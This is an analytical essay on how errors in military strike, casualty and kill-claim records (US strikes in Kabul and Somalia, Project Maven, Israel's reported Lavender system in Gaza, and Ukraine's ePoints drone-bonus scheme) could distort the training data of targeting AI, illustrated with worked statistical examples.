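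In September, a Times investigation showed that the dead were members of one family and contradicted the official account of the bombs. The United States then called the strike a "tragic mistake". The Defense Department's inspector general later blamed confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new information as support for existing beliefs. The investigation report remained classified, so outsiders could not see which images the analysts had misread.

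Without the reporters, the military's files would probably have kept a clip of a man putting containers into a car, labeled "car bomb". Such an error is hard to catch because a reviewer who watched the clip again would see the same containers and could easily agree with the label. Just Security suggests that software trained on old car-bomb attacks may have flagged the car, but also says it is impossible to know how the target was selected. On the public evidence, the Kabul strike was a human error that could have become training data, and nobody has shown that AI contributed to it.

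The correction came quickly because the strike was in a capital city. Most American strikes in Afghanistan hit remote areas, often with no working phone lines. After the war, Khan's team went to Barang, a farming hamlet in the south, and visited 15 households. They reported losing an average of five civilian relatives each, the great majority to air strikes. Many people also admitted having relatives in the Taliban. Some of the dead were men who had run from night raids by Afghan paramilitaries, who arrested any male they caught and demanded money for his release. From the air, the Americans mistook the running men for Taliban. No Pentagon press release mentioned these deaths. The families had no death certificates, so the reporters had to check the names on gravestones.

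### Project Maven and the strike at Barisha

Software from Project Maven, the Pentagon's drone-video programme, reached combat zones in December 2017, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis published jointly by Airwars and The Intercept. The analysis draws on Katrina Manson's 2026 book *Project Maven*, the best account of the programme. The software arrived in Iraq, in Syria and at Baledogle, an air base in Somalia where American special forces were stationed. The developers had first trained the models on thousands of hours of Somali drone video. Colin Carroll, who was in charge of integrating Maven, described Somalia to Manson as "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known wars.

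Manson also revealed that Maven was used in the raid that killed the ISIS leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha in October 2019. While most of the surveillance focused on his compound, Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A survivor named Barakat, a farm labourer, told the American broadcaster NPR that he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press. The attack killed both friends and blew off his right arm. The military rejected his claim that they were civilians harmed by the strike, and never released the results of a second review.

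If Barakat's account is true, Maven correctly detected a vehicle on the road, and the mistake was treating it as hostile. A log of Maven's performance would show that the software had found a vehicle that people had overlooked, and the strike would have no civilian death on record because the claim was rejected. A developer could therefore mistake Barisha for one of the program's successes.

### Before and after Maven in Somalia

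US Africa Command acknowledged almost no civilian harm in Somalia. On 1 April 2018, an American strike hit a vehicle near the town of El Buur, and the command announced that the strike had killed five "terrorists" and no civilians (The Intercept, 2019). A year later, it admitted that two of the dead were a woman and a child. In early 2020, it still maintained that hundreds of strikes and raids over more than a decade had caused no other civilian casualties. Its internal documents, however, listed seven reports of harm from the first half of 2019 alone, with at least 18 people dead or wounded (The Intercept, 2020).

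Airwars therefore used its own records to compare the two years before December 2017 with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures:

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

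Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which leaves about 19 of the 54 extra deaths to attribute to deadlier strikes. Even the increase in deadliness is uncertain. If the shares in the last row mean roughly 9 of 64 strikes and 32 of 153, a gap at least that wide would occur by chance about one time in four.

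The rules for strikes also changed in 2017, when President Donald Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". This loosened a rule that had required near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians, and officers lower in the chain of command could now approve strikes. December 2017 is also a doubtful starting point for Maven, because the special operators in Somalia at first found the software useless and disconnected it, according to Lawfare's review of Manson's book. They later made some use of it to detect people and vehicles.

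Shabibi does not say that Maven caused the extra deaths, and notes that the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. He concludes that there is no evidence that AI made strikes more accurate or less harmful to civilians. Palantir, the company behind the current system, told Airwars and The Intercept that its technology is critical to protecting civilians. To settle the matter, a researcher would need to know whether the software found the target in each strike, and would need a death count independent of the command. DeCamp (2026) reports in *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* that the command has acknowledged 106 strikes in Somalia in 2026, but stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025.

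### What Maven learned from

Errors in the strike records may never have affected Maven's first models, which only had to find objects that labellers can mark from the video, such as people and vehicles. Manson reports that these models still detected objects with less than 30 percent accuracy in unfamiliar terrain, and at times less than 10 percent.

The risk is greater for later versions because the programme moved from sorting objects to picking out possible targets in live video, as Manson told the Carnegie Endowment. To label someone as hostile, labellers would need intelligence reports, strike records or their own judgment. At Tokhar and in Kabul, the military's judgment and first records were both wrong.

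The Pentagon has not published the rules its labellers followed, the share of labels that anyone checked, or the error rate among those checked. It is also not public whether Maven's developers ever used the results of strikes as labels, or whether they corrected their data when the military reversed a finding, as it did for Zerai and Kabul. Every American military command now uses Maven, according to The Wire China.

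## Who counted as a militant in Gaza

American analysts in Iraq, Syria and Afghanistan assessed targets one at a time. Israeli intelligence officers say that in Gaza the army used a computer program to make an initial assessment of almost every resident, and that the program was trained to identify militants using data that included rescue workers. The Israeli army denies using any such program.

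On 7 October 2023, fighters led by Hamas, the Palestinian movement that governed the Gaza Strip, killed about 1,200 people in Israel. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) then decided to treat every member of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller group, as a target, regardless of rank. In earlier wars, the target list held a few dozen senior men, and an officer had to cross-check the evidence on each. The army now needed tens of thousands of names it did not have because it had not routinely tracked junior members.

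### Scores from 1 to 100

The army filled the gap with software called Lavender, according to +972 Magazine's *Lavender* (2024), an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham. He interviewed six anonymous intelligence officers who had used AI to find targets during the war. They said the army gave the program information about known members of the two groups. Lavender learned which features these men shared, then looked for the same features in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It scored almost everyone from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, and a high enough score made a person a potential target. Four of the officers said the list of potential targets held as many as 37,000 people at one stage.

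The commander of Unit 8200, the signals intelligence unit that developed Lavender, described a similar "target machine" in a 2021 book. His examples of incriminating features included being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing address often. These may have been useful signs in peacetime. Once the bombing started, hundreds of thousands of civilians were also changing address, and one officer told Abraham that Palestinians change phones all the time in war. If Lavender used such features, ordinary people would have looked more like the militants in its training data just as the army began to rely on it.

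The IDF rejected the whole account, telling the Guardian that it has no AI system that identifies "terrorist operatives" or predicts whether someone is one. It said Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. It also said its directives require analysts to independently verify that each target meets the definitions in international law.

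Some of this is compatible with what the officers said, since the army was describing its rules and the officers their daily practice. One officer spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to make sure it was a man. But a system that rates people by their resemblance to militants is more than a database, and there is some evidence from before the war that the army had one. In February 2023 the head of Unit 8200's AI centre, speaking as "Colonel Yoav", told a conference in Tel Aviv about a tool for locating dangerous people, which had found 200 targets during the fighting of May 2021, according to Ynet. Abraham obtained the slides, which showed a program that takes in data on existing Hamas members and rates other Palestinians by their similarity to them. The colonel explained that his team ranked the results and set the threshold. Human Rights Watch believes that this tool was either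 Lavender or a close relative built on the same technology. The army has not published anything that would confirm or rule this out.

### Rescue workers in the training data

One of Abraham's sources, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included data on employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, including civil defence workers, in the training. He did not regard these people as militants.

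The IDF told the Guardian that a lawful target is a member of an organised armed group, such as Hamas's military wing, or a person who takes a direct part in the fighting. Working as a firefighter on a ministry payroll does not meet that definition, though some firefighters may also have served in the armed wing. The others were false positives in the training data.

Mistakes like this are easy to make when the enemy is also the government. One officer asked Abraham whether someone who helps Hamas without a salary, or who left it years ago, is an operative. Human Rights Watch says the army has banned Palestinian human rights organisations in the West Bank as "terrorist groups", and warns that definitions this broad would bias any program trained on them. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) describes a hypothetical model that looks only for men of fighting age connected to somebody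 in Hamas's political, military or administrative apparatus. An analyst could learn very little from such a model about whether the army could lawfully attack the person.

The army could loosen its criteria for a militant in two ways, which the officers do not distinguish in their accounts. It could lower the score at which a person became a target, which marks more people without changing the program. Or it could widen the definition of a militant in the training data, which changes the kind of person the program looks for. An officer can reverse the first change in a moment by raising the score again. To reverse the second, developers have to find the mislabeled examples, remove them and retrain the program.

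### Known militants and everybody else

A list of known militants doesn't come with a list of known civilians. Everyone not on it is unexamined. Researchers call training a classifier on this kind of data positive-unlabelled learning. *In-Context Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2026) gives a medical example, in which diagnosed patients are the known positives and the supposedly healthy comparison group includes people with undiagnosed disease.

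The usual solution needs a little algebra. Let *y* = 1 if a person really is a militant, *s* = 1 if he is on the list, and *x* stand for his recorded features. Suppose every militant has the same chance *c* of being on the list, whatever his features. Then the share of people with features *x* who are on the list is *c* times the share who are militants, and *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) turns this round to get the quantity the user wants:

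Pr(*y* = 1 | *x*) = Pr(*s* = 1 | *x*) / *c*

A program can learn the probability that a person with given habits is on the list, because the developers know who is on it. If the list includes one militant in five (*c* = 0.2), and 10 percent of the people with certain phone habits are on it, then half of the people with those habits are militants (0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5).

All this depends on the list being a random selection of militants. Teisseyre, Furmańczyk and Mielniczuk (2024), in *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, call it much more realistic to assume that the chance of a label depends on a person's features. In Gaza it almost certainly did, since Israeli intelligence had followed commanders and largely ignored the men under them. An invented example shows how badly this can mislead a ranking:

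| | People who phone like commanders | People who phone like foot soldiers |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Militants among them | 100 | 600 |
| Share of those militants on the list | 50% | 5% |
| People on the list | 50 | 30 |
| Share of the group on the list | 5% | 3% |

The program would score the first group higher, although it contains one-sixth as many militants. Many of the other 900 people in that group might be officials, who also often phone other officials. The weakness would have been worst for the junior members Lavender was supposed to find.

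Lavender probably used positive-unlabelled learning, but this is unconfirmed. Human Rights Watch reports that the February 2023 presentation described this method, so the answer depends on whether Lavender was the tool presented. The legal scholar Emelie Andersin, in the Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology*, instead describes Lavender as using ordinary supervised learning. What Abraham's sources said fits either description.

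*Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Jain, White and Radivojac, 2017) explains that a common approach to positive-unlabelled data is to train an ordinary classifier to separate the labelled cases from the unlabelled ones, and that this works very well under mild conditions. Human Rights Watch's claim that the method relies largely on "unsubstantiated guesswork" is therefore too sweeping. The problem in Gaza was with the list, which was probably not a random selection of militants and, if Abraham's source is right, included people who were not militants.

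### A hundred wrong names

Wrong names on the list do damage well beyond themselves, because the program looks for more people like them. Take a hypothetical town with 100,000 men. Analysts have a list of 1,000 "militants", of whom 900 are fighters and 100 are rescue workers, and the program can tell the groups apart by their phone records:

| Group | Men | On the list | Share on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
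| Fighters | 5,000 | 900 | 18% |
| Rescue workers | 400 | 100 | 25% |
| Everyone else | 94,600 | 0 | 0% |

Although the list is 90 percent correct, the rescue workers get the highest scores in town because a larger share of them is on it. The program would mark all 400 of them before it marked any fighter. A group's risk depends on the share of its members on the list, and a small organisation with a payroll is much easier to list than a secret army. Dividing by *c* does not help, because it changes every score by the same factor, so their order stays the same.

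If the town had 2,000 rescue workers, the same 100 names would be 5 percent of them. Rescue workers would then rank below the fighters but above everyone else, so they would be the next group targeted if somebody lowered the threshold. The officer whom Abraham calls B. described something similar. He said the army attacked at a lower threshold on days without enough targets, and when it defined an operative more broadly, the machine "started bringing us all kinds of civil defense personnel, police officers". He thought it a shame to waste bombs on them.

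B.'s account fits a contaminated list but doesn't prove that the list caused the errors. Civil defence workers in Gaza answered to a Hamas-run ministry, so their phone records may have resembled those of Hamas members, and a program trained on perfect labels might also have mistaken them for militants. The groups also overlap in real data, which would spread the error more thinly over more people. To separate the two explanations, a developer would have to remove the rescue workers from the training data, retrain the program, and count how many it still marked.

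### Ninety percent of what?

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked. They judged that Lavender was right about 90 percent of them, and the army then approved the lists for general use. The Guardian's *The machine did it coldly* (2024), which drew on the same six interviews, attributes the check to Unit 8200, so the program's makers apparently checked their own work, as the Patriot office did in 1991. Yahoo's *Israeli Military Using AI to Select Targets in Gaza* (2024) notes that it is unclear how the staff did the check.

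The 10 percent is the share of Lavender's marks that were wrong, not the share of civilians it marked. If 3,700 of 37,000 marks were wrong, Lavender wrongly marked only about one in 600 residents who were not militants. Gaza has so many civilians that even a rate that low puts thousands of them on the list. The 2021 tool may have had an easier task. Ynet reported that it picked out rocket unit leaders from a pool of known militants, and success at that is weak evidence that a tool can search a whole population accurately.

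The measured error rate depends far more on the definition of a militant than on chance. If the staff checked 300 people and found 30 errors, the true rate was probably between 7 and 14 percent. According to Abraham's sources, the check measured "affiliation with Hamas", but elsewhere in the article he writes that the failing 10 percent were not members of the armed wing at all, which is a different test. A checker who accepted the loose definition from the training data would have passed a civil defence worker as correct, so the check would have missed errors that came from the training labels.

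A hypothetical calculation gives an idea of the size of the problem. The sample implies that 3,700 of the 37,000 were wrong and 33,300 right. Suppose that 15 percent of those 33,300, or 4,995 people, had some tie to Hamas but did not belong to the armed wing. The total number of errors would then be 8,695, or 23.5 percent. If *e* is the error rate the checkers found and *d* the share of their "correct" cases that fail the stricter definition, the true rate is *e* + (1 − *e*)*d*:

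| Assumed *d* | People wrongly marked | Share of 37,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3,700 | 10% |
| 5% | 5,365 | 14.5% |
| 15% | 8,695 | 23.5% |
| 30% | 13,690 | 37% |

Nobody outside the army knows *d*. It would be zero if the checkers applied the strict definition, and they may also have rejected a few real members for lack of evidence. The sample also came from a single point in time, but the threshold kept changing. People added to the list only because the threshold was lowered are more likely to be misidentified than people at the top, so the 10 percent figure may have been right in October but too low on days when commanders were demanding more targets.

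The length of Lavender's list is weak evidence for or against its accuracy. American and Israeli estimates before the war put Hamas's armed wing at 25,000 to 30,000 people, according to the Guardian, but Lavender also covered Islamic Jihad.

B. blamed most of Lavender's mistakes on phones. A Hamas member would give his phone to a son, an older brother or "just a random man", and the army would bomb the new owner at home. The label was right for the phone's previous owner, and a reviewer who looked at the same phone records might well have confirmed it. The check on the target's sex could catch only mistakes that involved women. American records also tended to count men killed in strikes as fighters.

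RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* found no indication of any process for correcting the model while the army was using it. The officers' accounts also conflict on timing. Abraham dates the general approval to about two weeks into the war, but one of his sources, E., said that the mass bombing of junior militants took place only in the first week or two. These dates probably can't both be exact, so it remains unclear how many of the 37,000 the army attacked on the basis of Lavender's output.

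### Strikes without a result

In earlier wars in Gaza, Israeli intelligence checked after each assassination whether the target was dead and how many civilians had died with him, partly by listening to relatives' phone calls. Abraham's sources said that the army dropped this check for the junior men AI had marked, to save time. The air force reported only whether the building had blown up. Three sources knew of a strike on a family home when the target was elsewhere. In another case, an officer learned that the target was at home at 8 p.m., but the bombs fell at 3 a.m., after he had moved his family to another house. Two other families with children were in the building.

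The strikes therefore produced a reliable label for damage to the house but none for the man, so a developer could not have learned from these records that Lavender had picked the wrong person, or that the right person had survived.

The number of civilians in each house was also an estimate. According to the same officers, software took the number of residents before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood that had supposedly left. A house with ten prewar residents in a district thought to be half empty counted as five people, even if several displaced families had moved in. A program trained on these figures as outcome labels would learn to reproduce the formula.

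### Counting dead militants

Gaza's health ministry publishes the names and ages of the dead but does not separate fighters from civilians, so the count of dead militants came from Israeli sources, and it changed in odd ways. Most of the figures below come from +972 Magazine's August 2025 article *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, a joint investigation with Local Call and the Guardian. The last comes from the Washington Examiner's *Israel accepts Gaza Health Ministry’s estimate of 70,000 Palestinians killed during war*.

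| Date | Who gave the figure | Militants killed since 7 October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Senior security official | Over 10,000 |
| December 2023 | Military assessment for the government | 7,860 |
| February 2024 | Army | 13,000, then 12,000 a week later |
| August 2024 | Army | 17,000 |
| October 2024 | Army | 14,000 "with high probability" |
| November 2024 | Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu | Close to 20,000 |
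| January 2025 | Chief of staff Herzi Halevi | 20,000 |
| May 2025 | Military intelligence database | 8,900 |
| Shortly before the October 2025 ceasefire | Army | At least 22,000 |

The running total of militants killed fell three times, which could only happen if somebody changed their mind about who the dead were. In September 2024, between the announcements of 17,000 and 14,000, Israel Hayom (2024) reported that the army had confirmed 10,000.

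Unlike the public totals, the database that the journalists obtained starts from 47,653 named people whom military intelligence considers active in the two armed wings. Intelligence sources said that the names come from the groups' own captured documents, which the journalists could not verify. By May 2025 the army was certain that 7,330 of the listed people were dead and thought another 1,570 probably were. A specific piece of intelligence supports each death that the army considers certain.

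An official security source told the journalists that the larger figures, such as 17,000, were estimates based largely on officers' testimony, at a time when the army relied on "commanders saying 'I killed five terrorists'". An officer from a battalion in Rafah testified that the battalion had killed around 100 Palestinians and recorded them all as terrorists, though all but two were unarmed. The newspaper Haaretz found that of 200 "terrorists" the army said one division had killed in the Netzarim Corridor, a strip of land across Gaza, only ten could be verified as Hamas members.

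Neither case gives an exact error rate, because an unarmed man may still belong to the armed wing, and some of the other 190 unverified people at Netzarim may have been militants. But a record in which 5 percent of the "terrorist" labels have supporting evidence is close to useless for training a system to recognise militants.

Unit 8200's commander sent his subordinates a daily "war dashboard" of militants killed, and one source compared the officers watching it to a football crowd. Itzhak Brik, a retired general and former army ombudsman, said that soldiers lied about how many militants they had killed because the army measured success that way. British pilots in 1944 also overclaimed, without such a dashboard, so lying may explain only part of the excess in the Gaza counts.

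### Eighty-three percent

The journalists divided the 8,900 named dead by the health ministry's total at the time, 53,000, and concluded that at least 83 percent of the dead were civilians. "At least" is too strong, because the calculation counts everyone who is not on the list of dead operatives as a civilian, which mistakes unlabelled cases for negative ones. Their intelligence sources said the database leaves out militants whom the army could not identify by name, and Gazans who fought without belonging to either group. The journalists reply that the health ministry has probably undercounted the dead as well, which would raise the civilian share again if most of the uncounted were civilians.

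The public totals, 20,000 militants among 53,000 dead, imply that 11,100 of the 44,100 people not on the list of dead operatives, or one in four, were fighters. The ministry has identified most of the dead as women or children, according to *Israel military reported to accept death toll of around 70,000 in Gaza* (Ayyub, 2026). If that was already true in May 2025, at most 17,600 of the unlisted dead were men. Assuming that few of the women and children were fighters, nearly two-thirds of those men would have to have been. The civilian share was probably between the 62 percent implied by the public totals and 83 percent, and the age and sex of the dead suggest it was in the upper part of that range.

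At the end of July 2025, the army did not dispute the database's figures, telling +972 Magazine and Local Call that counting the dead was a complex process that cross-checked many intelligence sources. Three weeks later, after the Guardian asked about the same data, the army said it wanted to rephrase its answer and called the figures incorrect, but gave no others. It also said its assessments used bomb damage assessment, a procedure that Abraham's sources said the army had dropped for junior targets.

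In January 2026 Israeli media reported that senior officers accepted a total of about 70,000 dead and were still working out which of them had been "terrorists". The army said the published details did not reflect its official data. By July neither the army nor the government had issued a comprehensive count, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF killed over 400 Hamas, Palestinian Islamic Jihad terrorists since October*. The newspaper estimated that civilians made up at least 60 percent of the dead in 2023 and 2024, and substantially more from January to October 2025. The Guardian's *Civilians made up 15 of every 16 people killed by Israel* (2025) reported that ACLED, an independent conflict tracker, found about 15 civilians in every 16 dead for part of that second period.

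The Jerusalem Post also concluded that at least half of those killed since the ceasefire were combatants, based on an army figure of about 420 militants and a United Nations estimate of 1,000 dead. Those figures give about 42 percent, and the share reaches half only if Hamas killed at least 160 of the 1,000 and those deaths are excluded. The newspaper says Hamas killed "dozens" or more.

If the captured membership documents are genuine, they offer a better test of Lavender than the October 2023 sample, because they don't depend on phone records. The army could count how many of the 37,000 people on Lavender's list appear among the 47,653 names. Those names would leave out some real fighters and might include cooks or men who had left years before. The army has not published such a comparison, and the journalists could not make one because they obtained the database's totals without the names.

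## Drone video and kill points in Ukraine

Ukraine's government rewards units for each hit they can show on video, whereas the Israeli army's totals of dead militants depended largely on what officers reported. The Ukrainian system has probably produced the largest set of checked strike records from any war. A separate collection of battlefield images, partly from the drones that film the strikes, trains the software that helps crews find targets.

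### From strike to points

The programme's official name is the Army of Drones Bonus, and soldiers call the rewards ePoints. It began as a trial in August 2024 and covered more than 420 drone units by mid-2025, according to Shevko (2025), in *Ukraine's drone war gets gamified*. In a typical claim, a first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small flying bomb that the pilot steers through its onboard camera, attacks the target. A reconnaissance drone with a zoom lens watches from a distance.

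To claim points, a unit uploads drone video to DELTA, the Ukrainian forces' battlefield management software. The Washington Post's *Ukraine turns war into a video game*, from May 2026, puts the minimum at two videos per claim. Analysts in Kyiv then watch the footage and classify the result as "hit" or "destroyed", as one of them explained in the BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points*. Each category earns a different number of points. Units spend the points on drones, ground robots and jamming equipment in an online shop run by Brave1, the government's defence technology agency. Brave1 now also checks the claims.

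The rewards are large. Units ordered $1 billion of equipment in the shop's first year (Laichter, 2026, *Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units for downing jet drones*). The Defence Ministry also publishes a ranking of units by points. Crews can earn cash for destroyed equipment as well. A soldier quoted in ArmyInform's *There are rewards in E-Points and monetary ones* (2026) said the whole crew of four to six gets the payment, no matter which pilot hit the target.

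Ukrainian crews therefore have a stronger material reason to overclaim than the Typhoon pilots had. But the government has a reason to catch them, because every false kill it credits diverts equipment that another unit could have used. The Patriot programme office had no such reason to doubt its own successes. The ministry also has a reason to overlook false claims, however, because it presents the total as proof that the programme works.

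### What a target is worth

The point values are officially secret, but officials and soldiers have disclosed many of them. Their accounts don't always agree:

| Result | Points in 2025 | Points in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Soldier killed | 2 or 3 at first, then 6, then 12 | 12 |
| Soldier wounded | No separate value reported | 8 |
| Drone operator killed | 3.2 (June) or 25 (August) | Twice an infantryman |
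| Tank destroyed | 40, or 8 in one account | 40 |
| Tank damaged or immobilised | 20 | 20 |

The figure of 8 points for a tank comes from The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Drone units competition awards e-points for the most kills*, which is based on a visit to one battalion in August 2025. Petrov reports in *Brave1 details evolving “ePoints” systems for decentralised procurement* that Brave1's director later gave the figures as 40 points for destroying a tank and 20 for immobilising one. The cut to 8 was therefore either short-lived or a misunderstanding.

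The 2026 values for soldiers come from The Times, as relayed by NDTV, but Brave1's director described 12 points for "inflicting a casualty", which could include the wounded. If there are separate rates for killed and wounded soldiers, reporting a wounded soldier as dead earns a unit 50 percent more points, and reporting a damaged tank as destroyed earns twice as many. Capture earns the most, at 120 points according to Firstpost, which cites The New York Times. It is also the easiest result to check, because prisoners can be counted.

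### Two cameras on one target

An FPV drone's own video usually ends at impact, whether or not the explosive goes off. The Maverick missile's video in Kosovo had the same weakness. A reconnaissance drone watching the strike keeps filming, so its video can show whether the vehicle is burning or intact.

An invented example illustrates how much a second video could help. Suppose crews claim 100 kills, of which 50 are real. The second video shows convincing damage for 45 of the real kills and appears to show damage for 5 of the false ones. If checkers accept those 50 claims, 90 percent of the accepted records would be right, compared with half of the original claims. Five real kills would be left out of the record.

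Video also lets investigators recheck a claim later, because a DELTA record can keep the images with the label. At Mortain, investigators could only compare a pilot's report with the wrecks that remained.

### Dead, wounded or already wrecked

Video is much better at showing that a drone hit a soldier than at showing whether he died. The Washington Post describes a clip in which the second drone zooms in on a motionless face, which is about as clear as such evidence gets, but the newspaper could not independently verify this brigade's videos. Emil Kastehelmi of the Black Bird Group, a Finnish organisation that analyses the war, told the Post that Ukraine's casualty reports do not separate the wounded from the dead.

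The programme counted 819,737 video-confirmed strikes in 2025. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, in *“Army of Drones Bonus” program delivers results*, listed nearly 240,000 soldiers "killed or critically wounded", 62,000 hits on light vehicles, 29,000 on heavy vehicles and 32,000 on strike and reconnaissance drones. These add up to about 363,000, or 44 percent of the total, and the announcement has no breakdown of the rest. The programme also counts hits on weapons and shelters, and a hit on a shelter is poor evidence of what happened to anyone inside.

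The wording became stronger as others repeated it. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's Defense Ministry rewards bonuses to drone units based on battlefield results* (2026) turned the 240,000 into "confirmed kills", and Army Technology (2026) wrote that all 819,737 strikes had "eliminated" Russian targets. Officials have also blurred the difference between killed and injured. Digital State UA's *Drone Bonus Program* reported 18,000 soldiers "eliminated" in September 2025, then said the reward was for "eliminating or injuring" them. A developer who took damage labels from these summaries would train a system on deaths that the original records don't establish.

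The number of recorded strikes can also exceed the number of vehicles hit. A soldier named Dymytro complained to the BBC that units attacked already disabled vehicles to earn more points. If one crew immobilises a tank and another burns it, both can submit genuine videos with correct labels, and the database will hold two successful strikes on one tank. This problem is much older than the points system. Near Falaise, aircraft machine-gunned one abandoned troop carrier twelve times.

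Oryx, an open-source project that lists individual vehicles with photographic or video evidence of loss, can help check the ministry's hit count. *Linked Data on Geo-annotated Events and Use Cases* (2025) describes a public tracker built on its lists. The ministry's hits should exceed Oryx's losses even if both are accurate, because some hits only damage a vehicle and others repeat an earlier strike. Oryx also misses vehicles whose images never become public. A proper comparison would match each strike to a vehicle, but that requires the individual reports in DELTA, which only authorised users can open.

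Decoys are harder to assess because the ministry's totals don't list them separately. FPV pilots fly their drones up to the target and should recognize many decoys that would have fooled an aircrew in 1991. But the video can break up in the last seconds, and a burning decoy looks much like a burning vehicle from the reconnaissance drone. James Andreasen, a US Army helicopter pilot who spent six months with the American mission supporting Ukraine, wrote for the Modern War Institute that soldiers using systems like DELTA should train to handle decoys, duplicate reports and conflicting classifications.

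### Strikes without footage

The two-video rule also leaves out real successes. Denys, a drone pilot, told Shevko that his crew had recently hit 11 infantrymen, seven motorcycles and three other vehicles. He said one of the two videos is often missing. The FPV's signal may fail early, or the reconnaissance drone may be busy directing artillery. A pilot from another regiment said his crews flew 10 to 15 kilometres behind Russian lines, where they could not confirm the results, so those missions didn't count.

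These gaps are more common far from the front and in terrain that hides the target, so a program trained on the confirmed strikes would underestimate what drones achieve there. The gaps may be shrinking. Ukraine confirmed more than 12,000 strikes beyond 20 kilometres in November 2026, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Sets New Record With Over 51,000 Verified Strikes Against Russian Troops*.

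The same report allows a rough check on reported losses of soldiers. Using unit reports and intelligence, the General Staff counted more than 68,000 Russian personnel losses in November, and just over 51,000 of them had video in DELTA. The other 17,000 could be overclaims, but artillery, mines and infantry also cause losses that no drone films. President Volodymyr Zelensky has said drones account for over 80 percent of the targets Ukraine destroys. If that also holds for soldiers, drones would have caused about 54,000 of the losses, close to the video count. All these figures come from the Ukrainian government, so the comparison shows only that they are consistent with each other.

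Some effects can't be filmed. The head of Kvertus, a Ukrainian maker of jamming equipment, told Army Technology that successful jamming does not always leave obvious visual proof, although he saw no systemic bias against jamming units in the scheme. A program that compared weapons by confirmed results would still undervalue jammers, much as the kill counts of 1944 left out tanks that never reached the front.

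The points records also leave out misses, because a crew earns nothing by uploading one, so they can't provide a success rate. Fibre-optic drones, which receive their commands through a thin cable that an enemy can't jam, reportedly fail to hit their target as much as 80 percent of the time. In early 2026 Ukraine's Ministry of Defence added to DELTA a module called Mission Control, which replaced paper reports on drone missions, according to the ministry's *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit every day*. If crews record every flight there, including failures, developers could calculate the success rate.

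### The December 2024 reports

The closest thing to a published audit concerns a single brigade. In December 2024 the brigade reported more destroyed targets than Ukraine's best-known drone units, and neighbouring units doubted the figure. The journalist Yurii Butusov investigated and wrote in *Destruction rating* that the brigade had been very effective but that its records contained three kinds of error. It had logged one soldier's death several times, recorded two four-man assault groups as killed when the video showed that they were not, and marked an undamaged armoured vehicle as destroyed.

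Officials deducted 300 points, or 100 soldiers at the early value of three points each that Shevko gives. Butusov does not give the brigade's total, so the error rate is unknown. The brigade is also not a fair sample of all units, because neighbours had singled it out.

The label got through the checks even though video of the assault groups contradicted it. Butusov explains that a dispute over who distributed the drones had left it unclear whom the checkers answered to. After the correction, officials restored the checks and let neighbouring units see each other's strike reports. These units compete for the same drones, so they have good reason to look for false claims. However, they can check claims only where their own drones were watching, and Butusov warned that sharing the reports would increase competition for targets.

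The checkers' workload has grown greatly since then. *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback* (Averre, 2026) reports that Ukraine recorded 257,264 drone hits in October 2026, or about 8,300 a day. At five minutes each, checking a day's hits would take about 86 eight-hour shifts. The ministry announces the number of confirmed strikes but not the number of rejected claims, so outsiders can't tell whether the checks became looser as claims increased.

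A widely shared accusation that Ukrainian soldiers uploaded old or AI-generated strike clips is false. It was made in a Russian propaganda video that posed as an investigation by Ukrainian journalists, according to Ukrinform's *Russian propaganda spreads AI-generated fake investigation*. The video named no authors, and the website where soldiers supposedly bought the clips does not appear to exist.

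### Targets that score

The points influence what crews attack as well as what they report. Shevko reports that when an infantryman was worth only 3 points, some drone teams chased armoured carriers while Russian infantry came dangerously close. Commanders responded by raising the value of infantry. Some units also withheld intelligence from neighbouring units, or moved drones from quiet sectors to ones with more targets.

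Influencing crews is the purpose of the scheme. Mykhailo Fedorov, the minister behind it, told the BBC that when the values change, "we can see how motivation changes". The share of soldiers among the recorded targets has also changed a great deal:

| Period | Strikes counted | Share that hit soldiers |
|---|---|---|
| August to October 2025 | Over 130,000 | 25% |
| December 2025 | 106,859 | 33% |
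| January to mid-November 2026 | Over 2 million | About 16% |

The increase in late 2025 followed a doubling of the points for soldiers in September. Brave1's director told The Washington Post that the battlefield had dictated the change, because Russia had pulled its vehicles back from the front and was sending small groups of infantry forward instead. Both explanations may be right, and the totals alone aren't enough to distinguish them. The later fall came while the points for soldiers were still high, so points can't explain everything. The fall may reflect new categories of target, since the programme keeps expanding.

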